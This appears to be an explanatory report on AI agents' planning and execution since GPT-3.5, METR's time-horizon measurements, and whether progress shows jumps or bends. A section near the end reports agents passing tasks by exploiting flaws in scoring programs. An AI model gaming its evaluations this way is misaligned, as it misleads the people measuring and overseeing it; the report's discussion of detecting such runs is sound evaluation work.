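# Progress in AI Planning and Execution since GPT-3.5, and Whether It Will Cross a Threshold

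## What AI agents are and what a threshold in their ability would mean

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it reaches a goal or stops. A language model by itself only continues the text it is given, called the prompt. Most people first used one in this form in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Agents built on models of that generation failed at most tasks that take a person more than a few minutes. As of late 2026, agents finish some software tasks that would take a person about a week. Researchers disagree about whether progress will stay gradual or whether several abilities will combine to make agents far more capable in a short time. Much of the disagreement depends on what "threshold" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

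### The loop

Software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, turns its text into action. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version that METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, built around OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning about what to do next, then an action, such as a command that opens a file. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it, and adds the command and its outcome to the end of the prompt. The model writes its next step from the longer prompt. A request that the scaffold can carry out in this way is a tool call. The model's only record of earlier steps is the prompt, and METR's simplest scaffold dropped the earliest actions when the prompt grew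 too long.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a model tools to search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase within the page, and finish with an answer. They wrote sample runs by hand to show the model the format, and one of these shows the loop at work. It asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The run opens with a thought that lays out a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find the area's elevation. The first search returns the opening of the orogeny's page, and a lookup of "eastern sector" returns a sentence naming the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns only a notice that the name covers two distinct regions, so the next call searches for the High Plains of the United States. That page gives 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the run ends with this answer.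 Nobody could have written the fourth call in advance, because only the result of the third showed that it was needed.

Because the loop has several parts, an agent's score never measures the model alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a combination of the model, the harness, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. So agents may appear to improve sharply because the software around the model has changed, even if the model has not.

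### Planning and execution

Planning is choosing and revising a sequence of steps towards a goal. Execution is carrying out the steps correctly, which includes noticing and repairing mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. A sound plan is to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose on cost and travel time. If the agent leaves baggage out of the plan but does everything else perfectly, it makes a planning error. It books the ticket with the lowest fare, and baggage fees at the airport bring the total above the cost of a more expensive ticket. If the plan is complete but the agent copies down the wrong arrival time for the ninth flight, the booking is wrong because of an execution error.

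Sinha and colleagues built a test that ruled out planning as a cause of failure, so any mistakes would be failures of execution. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. These models answered without first writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5, which does reason in writing, had much less trouble and could carry out more than 2,100 such steps in a single turn.

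The opposite experiment holds the executor fixed and changes the plan. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) had one model plan a task on a website and another carry out the plan. They used 158 tasks that agents without a separate planner had failed in all 25 attempts. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor and plans written as lists of subgoals, the agent solved 5.7% of the tasks (nine) at least once in five runs when Gemini also wrote the plans, and 10.7% (seventeen) when OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini wrote them. GPT-4.1-mini solved only 5.1% when it carried out its own plans, so it seems to plan better than it executes, though the numbers are small. They also report that 45 of the 158 tasks were solved with at least one planning set-up, but that total pools nearly two hundred attempts per task, compared with the original 25, so some of the gain may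 come from trying more often.

The two abilities are harder to separate in everyday use. Many agents revise the plan after every result, as in the High Plains example, so an agent that misreads a result will turn a good plan into a bad one.

### The agents of 2022 and 2023

Early work had to show that language models could use tools at all. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other services. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and the researchers ran them and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict by at least a set margin. They then trained the model on the text with those calls included. On ASDiv, a set of maths problems, the model scored 40.4%, against 14.8% with its tools switched off and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. But Toolformer could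 not feed one tool's output into another, and the researchers limited it to one call per input so that it would not get stuck calling tools endlessly.

ReAct, published four months before Toolformer, already let a model make many tool calls in a row, choosing each one based on the last result. Yao and colleagues tested it in ALFWorld, a text game in which a player finds and uses objects around a simulated house, by comparing agents that wrote down thoughts between actions with agents that only acted. The best version with thoughts won 71% of games, and the best without them won 45%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, also writing down thoughts, won 78%. Agents without thoughts failed to break goals into subgoals or lost track of the state of the game. The method helped far less on questions that required several Wikipedia pages, where it scored 27.4%, slightly below the same model reasoning from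 memory without tools. A recurring fault was that the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

It is unclear how much planning these results demonstrate. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains in ALFWorld to how closely the sample runs in the prompt resembled the test games. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt the method. The objection has merit because Yao and colleagues wrote separate sample runs for each of the game's six task types, so the prompt always included an example similar to the problem the model had to solve.

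In spring 2023 the idea reached the public through AutoGPT, a program by the game designer Toran Bruce Richards. Its code page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, said it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". The essay *on autogpt* explains that the program used GPT-4 to generate, rank and carry out tasks, and an outside memory to keep track of its work. It became very popular within weeks. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that many developers who tried it found it unfit for production, and that it often got stuck in loops. Developers suspected that it kept repeating the same subtask because it had lost track of what it had already done.

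METR's more systematic tests from the same year gave similar results. Kinniment and colleagues set four agents twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but they could not overcome the difficulties that arose along the way. This is mostly a failure of execution, which as defined here includes repairing mistakes. The tests covered only four agents, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that the same models could do better with further training or better scaffolds.

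Newer agents still show the old faults, though less often. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model made the identical tool call three or more times in a row in 12.4% of its samples. Agent loops have meanwhile become a standard product feature, and *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) identifies a subtler danger in them, which is that an agent tends to grade its own work leniently and can keep revising it without getting closer to the goal.

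### Four meanings of "threshold"

A *jump* is a single advance far above what one would expect from past progress. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures jumps in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the improvement since the last record by the previous yearly rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. If a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800, the gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of earlier progress. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up the lost ground all at once does not count as having jumped.

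Where growth is exponential, the same calculation can be done in doublings. Suppose a measure of agents' ability doubles every six months, and a new agent scores eight times the last record six months after it was set. That is three doublings, or eighteen months of progress in six months, so the jump is one year. AI Impacts calls jumps of ten to a hundred years moderate and larger ones large. On this hypothetical measure, a ten-year jump within six months would take 21 doublings, a rise of about two million times. A bar that suits bridges and ships is therefore very high for a field moving this fast, where even a one-year jump would be startling.

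The size of a jump also depends on the past trend it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace (2020) estimates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of warships, which she used as a proxy for ships in general, had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend.

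A *bend* is a lasting change in the rate of growth, without a jump in level. Land speed records are close to a pure case. The pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress when it fitted one straight line to the whole series. Fitting several separate lines gives a few jumps of 12 to 25 years. Bends are hard to recognise early, and AI Impacts generally waits for two surprising results in a row before it treats faster growth as the new trend.

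A *usefulness threshold* is a level at which a steadily improving ability becomes worth relying on, so that its use changes suddenly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) gives the example of boats that improve a little every year until one can reach the next island. For agents, the threshold might be the point at which an employer stops checking every piece of work. AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds produce sudden gains in value for money. If guns became a hundred times more useful just above some muzzle speed, makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would pay accordingly. AI Impacts concedes that this argument is theoretical, and it assumes that somebody can foresee the payoff and knows how to spend money on reaching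 it.

A *feedback threshold* is a level at which AI speeds up its own development enough for progress to keep accelerating. Each gain has to lead to the next quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems, so an AI tool that made researchers 10% faster only once would not qualify. AI Impacts notes that such a process could look much like a discontinuity from outside but would not strictly be one, because each step would come only a little faster than the one before. It objects that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world.

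### When abilities "click"

People who expect a sudden change in agents often reason that finishing a long project takes planning, execution, memory for earlier decisions and the ability to notice one's own errors, all at once. Abilities click when the last missing one becomes good enough and the combined ability therefore improves much faster than any of its components. An agent that plans and writes code well but cannot tell when its code is broken will finish few long projects, however good its plans become. Once it can tell, it can finish many more with the planning and coding skill it already had.

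The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is the clearest historical example of a threshold. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing takes some 1,600 miles. Planes kept getting faster and flying further without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when their range was sufficient and John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. That was more than a century of progress at the old rate. Airspeed, one component of a fast crossing, improved smoothly that year. The airspeed records that AI Impacts followed from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years' progress,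 in 1956.

Some writers expect general intelligence to behave in this way. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage about a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". The passage treats the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which share most of their DNA, as a hint of this. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans excel at, so the size of the gap is little guide to what happens when engineers aim at those things directly. Neither side's evidence here is about agents.

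Clicking is a mechanism, while the four thresholds are patterns in the results, so evidence for one does not establish the other. A click may produce a jump, as it did over the Atlantic, or only a bend if the last component improves slowly. One pattern also doesn't imply the others. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but no bend followed, and some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. It crossed no usefulness threshold either, since its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss. In superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, the highest working temperature jumped in 1987 by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. That jump came with a bend, as the rate of increase went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Agents could improve steadily and still pass the point at which companies hand them whole projects. They could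 also begin to speed up AI research without any single model standing out from the one before.

Whether a history contains a jump or a bend also depends on the quantity plotted, as airspeed and crossing time show. The usual choice for agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent can finish with a stated probability.

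## How the length of task an agent can finish is measured

METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task an agent can finish, in March 2025 and usually reports it at a 50% chance of success. Most arguments about the speed of progress start from a chart of models' time horizons against their release dates. Whether the chart shows a jump or a bend depends partly on the agents and partly on how METR converts their passes and failures into a length of time.

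### From tasks to a time horizon

METR looks for tasks that a person or an agent can do from written instructions alone and that a program can score. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each must also be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes debugging a complex system as the typical long task, because each repair reveals new problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand.

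METR then hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agents. In the original study, they earned extra for speed or success, according to the blog post *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours rather than two and a half. If nobody tried the task or every attempt failed, a researcher or expert estimates the length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in METR's January 2026 suite lack a valid human time.

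The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks every run as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve that gives the probability of success p on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p equals one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length divides the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, by 2^β. A computer finds the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that sixteen variants of one problem count only as much as four unrelated tasks. The same formula, turned round, gives the length at which the agent succeeds with any other probability:

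length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the bracket comes to 1/4.

Suppose that an agent attempts equal numbers of tasks at four lengths, with these invented results:

| Time the task takes a person | Runs that succeed | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 16 minutes | 70% | 68% |
| 64 minutes | 30% | 32% |
| 256 minutes | 10% | 9% |

The results are symmetrical around 32 minutes on a logarithmic scale, so h is 32 minutes. The best-fitting slope is about 1.09, so the 80% horizon is 32 × (1/4)^(1/1.09), or about 9 minutes. No task in the example takes a person 32 or 9 minutes. Both figures come from the curve, so its shape matters a great deal.

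### What a time horizon does not mean

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. They are faster partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

A two-hour time horizon also does not mean that an agent can work unsupervised for two hours. An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon and one time in five on tasks at its 80% horizon. An employer deciding whether to stop checking its work would want something closer to the 99% horizon, which METR does not report. Measuring that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The time horizon is therefore a weak test of whether agents have crossed a threshold of usefulness, and is better suited to detecting sudden jumps or changes in the rate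 of progress.

METR compares agents with people who are new to the project, such as freelancers or recent hires. It thinks its times probably overstate how long the same work takes an expert who already knows the code. The tasks also have clear criteria for success, which much real work lacks. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

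An agent's even chance of finishing tasks of a given length reflects both differences between tasks and variation between runs of the same task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If runs were independent and the fitted curve correct, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have had the same result every time, but 83% did.

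This makes agents more consistent than their horizons suggest. If each run of the invented agent above succeeded independently at the rate the curve gives, requiring four successes out of four would cut its 50% horizon from 32 minutes to 7, a factor of 4.6. For real agents, Merlet Echavarría found an average factor of only about 2.4, a result that Zhao (2026) discusses in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. An agent's failures depend heavily on which task it gets, so running it again helps less than it would if runs were independent.

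### Two suites of tasks

The original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks. They came from HCAST (a broad collection of software tasks), RE-Bench (a few machine-learning research problems) and SWAA (a set of very short tasks). Only 14 would take a person eight hours or more.

In January 2026 METR replaced its earlier task suite with one of 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in some cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had human times for only 5 of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

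The new suite changed the estimates even though the models stayed the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With old scores lower and recent ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, though the two trends cover slightly different sets of models. METR also changed the software that runs the agents, but a separate comparison showed that this mattered much less than the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Even so, the choice of tasks can evidently cause a modest bend in the trend.

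Even the larger suite had few tasks that the newest models could not do, and METR said in January that it was working on evaluations for stronger models. The problem remained in November 2026, when METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that timing people on long tasks takes so much skilled work. Four attempts at a forty-hour task take up to 160 hours, and a failed attempt yields no completion time.

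### Too few long tasks

METR estimates the uncertainty in each horizon by resampling its data. It draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, allowing repeats at each stage. It refits the curve to each new sample and measures how much the horizon estimates vary. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on the larger one.

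Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was again at the limit of what the suite can measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about twelve times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is about two years of progress at the long-run rate of one doubling roughly every seven months. An estimate this uncertain could easily hide a jump worth a year of progress, or make steady improvement look like a jump.

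The interval is so wide because the best agents pass most of the tasks in the suite, none of which is longer than 30 hours. Estimating the 50% point requires tasks long enough for the agent to fail about half the time, and the suite has too few of these for an agent that passes nearly everything. Two such agents could differ greatly in ability and still get similar scores. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. A jump of almost any size in that range could fail to show up on the chart.

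When there are few long tasks, a handful of them can also change the estimate substantially. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR recalculated the horizons using only the tasks it had never published. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from excluding the five RE-Bench tasks, which are public. Opus 4.6 had passed every run of one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR thinks the high scores were real and the estimate is noisy because it relies on so few tasks.

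A cluster of failures can lower a model's measured horizon. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon of any model, at 59 minutes. Yet shash42 (2025) points out in *How to game the METR plot* that it succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks of two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve, including the part for shorter tasks.

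### The choice of curve

The logistic curve is convenient, but nobody has derived it from how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to maths problems, makes this point and also tries a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons, so rankings may depend less on the choice of curve than exact horizons do.

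METR's March 2026 note shows how failures on very short tasks can distort the estimated horizons. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent manages 90%, the error is large, and the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to reduce it. A flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one, so the 80% horizon goes down and the 50% horizon goes up. METR tested the effect by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this made the agent strictly better, its 50% horizon, the usual headline measure, fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

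METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including curves with a built-in failure rate on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%, changes that generally stayed within the published intervals. The method that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave every model the same slope, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

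Until 3 March 2026, the calculation also mistakenly applied an extra penalty to steep slopes, which made every curve too flat. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Errors of this kind matter for the threshold question because they are largest for the newest models, where one would look for a bend in the trend.

The shape of the curve is also weaker evidence of how agents fail than it may seem. An agent might be equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, or it might become more or less error-prone as the task goes on. Zhao proves that all three patterns can produce exactly the same horizon curve whenever β is below 1, which is the case when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. This is possible because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within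 each task, but the rate is higher on some tasks than on others. At great lengths almost all its successes come from the easier tasks, so the combined curve flattens as if the agent became less error-prone the longer it worked. A flattening curve is therefore no evidence that agents that get through the early stages of a project can keep going indefinitely.

### Errors in the human times

The task lengths on the horizontal axis are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Tasks whose recorded lengths are too high by chance tend to end up among the longest, so METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded, and the agents that can do them are probably less capable than they appear.

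To estimate how errors in the task lengths affect the horizons, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. By this estimate, the errors made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but correcting for them would cut Opus 4.6's by 25 to 40%. METR stresses that the extrapolation is very uncertain. In a cruder check, it treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%. Some still exceeded eight hours, so a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated cannot explain the long horizons.

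Other errors make the measured horizons too short. METR's average leaves out people who failed, many of whom would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because an error that multiplies all the task lengths by the same amount shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, it would have recorded those tasks as too short, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without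 more data from METR.

Measures that compare agents' success rates with people's are even more fragile. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human one. For Claude Opus 4.5, that gives the figure in the title, which is over 800,000 years. The same method gives 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The two curves run almost parallel, so a small change in either can greatly shift the point where they cross. The estimated date at which AI matches people on this measure moved much less, from early to late 2026.

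### Runs that game the scoring

An agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs where this may have happened. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

Those decisions can affect the trend. If reviewers miss the cheating, the measured horizon is too long. If they mark the run as a failure, it may be too short, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. A new model that cheats more often than its predecessors could therefore appear to improve sharply or to stall, depending on how well reviewers catch the cheating. Because there are only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, a few such runs could affect the result.

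### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains in ability

Even with perfect data, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks might be a much smaller achievement than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. METR's chart shows both as rises of the same height because each is a tenfold increase. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent increases linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human.

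Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty largely from which models solved it, so a task that only strong models can do counts as hard even if people finish it quickly. They then related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were on average hardly any harder for models. Even if a model's ability grew at a constant pace, its time horizon would therefore rise sharply through that range.

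Nguyen and Fithian checked their approach by hiding some task families and predicting the results. Their estimates beat the straight-line version on all twelve measures, though for most individual models the advantage was too small to be clear. The advantage came largely from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the two methods give nearly the same results, so the finding affects how one reads the growth of 2023 and 2024 much more than the latest scores. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

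They also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, this plot was almost identical to METR's original chart, and closer to it than their corrected time horizons were. METR's straight line may therefore measure general ability at these tasks well, even where it gives the wrong number of minutes.

Nobody knows whether the straight line continues beyond the 30 hours that the January 2026 suite covers, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it does. Month-long projects may not be much harder for an agent than week-long ones, because both mostly require it to keep track of its work and repair its mistakes. If so, agents that had mastered week-long projects would soon finish month-long ones. They would really be completing much longer work, even though their underlying ability had improved no faster than before.

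## What the measurements show from GPT-3.5 to late 2026

Between March 2022 and November 2026, the length of tasks that the best agents complete about half the time grew from 36 seconds to roughly a working week. That is about a 4,000-fold increase, or twelve doublings in 56 months. METR's measurements from this period can reveal two of the four kinds of threshold, jumps and bends. No release was clearly years ahead of the trend, but growth sped up around 2024.

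### Time horizons by model

The table gives METR's estimates for models that were at or near the frontier when they were released. The models without "Claude" in their names are OpenAI's.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | METR task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – | original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 10.3 minutes | original |
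| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | January 2026, corrected |
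| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – | November 2026 |

These figures do not form a single series. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the January 2026 suite. It left out GPT-3.5 and older models because they would have needed large changes to the scaffold. The January figures also predate the March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they are calculated as if the human times were exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals widened by 14%.

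The last row is the least certain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for the figure of a working week, or about 40 hours. METR obtained this figure with new, much longer tasks, and most of the human times for those tasks are estimates. The record also has a gap just before this row. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, together with its warning about measurements above 16 hours, but it had no horizons at that time for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Reliable measurements are therefore scarcest for the months when they would be most useful for judging whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

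### Was any release a jump?

The table uses AI Impacts' method to calculate how far ahead of the trend five releases were. The first calculation uses the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, and the second uses the faster rate METR measured for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days.

| Release | Compared with | Doublings | Months between releases | Lead at 7 months per doubling | Lead at 131 days per doubling |
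|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 10 months | – |
| o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | o3 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 2 months | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0 | –1 month |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6 months | 3 months |

GPT-4, the oldest release in the table, has the largest lead, at about ten months ahead of the long-run trend. That trend includes the faster growth of later years, which makes the lead look smaller. Measured against the trend from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3.5 in 2022, when horizons doubled about every nine months, GPT-4 was about sixteen months ahead. These early figures are based on tasks that take a person seconds, so a small timing error makes a large difference to the result.

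The leads since then have been smaller, ranging from one month behind to three months ahead at the 131-day rate. Steady growth, measured imprecisely, would produce similar variation. Other companies released models between some of these, so the true steps were probably even smaller. None is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

Only Opus 4.6 has an interval wide enough to allow for a larger jump. It runs from no improvement on Opus 4.5 to nearly two years ahead of the seven-month trend, but nothing in particular suggests that a jump occurred.

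### The bend around 2024

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated a doubling time of about seven months. The estimate is shorter for periods that start later.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | original | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| from 2023 | original | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
| from 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
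| from 2024 | original | 109 days | – |
| from 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | – |
| METR's November 2026 update | November 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) | – |

A single exponential at the old rate, doubling every 196 days, doesn't fit both GPT-4 and the models of 2026. GPT-4's horizon on the January suite was 3.5 minutes. At that rate, the best agents would have reached about two and a half hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about twelve. Starting from the top of GPT-4's interval instead gives just under five hours, slightly less than the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. Starting from 3.5 minutes, the trend gives less than seven hours by November 2026, when the reported horizon was a working week.

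For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against a continually rising growth rate, but it does not rule out a change from one exponential to a steeper one. The comparison also predates most of the evidence for such a change. When METR later used the January 2026 estimates in the full series, a single exponential fitted slightly less well than before.

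It is harder to establish how much growth sped up, partly because it seems to have paused just beforehand. On the January suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version had 3.6, and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had about 4. A trend measured from 2024 starts at the end of this pause, so the recovery raises the measured growth rate. But on the original suite, GPT-4's horizon rose from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes between the same two versions, so whether growth appears to have paused depends on which tasks METR used.

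The other difficulty is the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, since agents passed through most of this range in 2024. But the flat region doesn't fully explain the fast growth, which should otherwise have slowed once horizons exceeded half an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 5 hours 20 minutes nine months later. Horizons therefore doubled about every 113 days above this range, still much faster than every seven months.

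So the bend is probably real, though the 89-day figure exaggerates it. The time horizons show no sign of a second bend. The 3.6 months reported in November 2026 is close to the pace of 2025. It is about three weeks longer than the 89 days, but the tasks have changed too much for that difference to be meaningful.

### The same question on other tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian explain that its statistical method, which is similar to theirs, estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together. Because the index does not convert ability into human working time, Epoch can combine very different tests, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

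The best scores on this index began to rise roughly twice as fast in early 2024. This is evidence that the bend is real, because the flat region in METR's tasks cannot have caused the faster rise on this index. The evidence is not fully independent, since companies' training for coding and maths would have raised scores on both measures.

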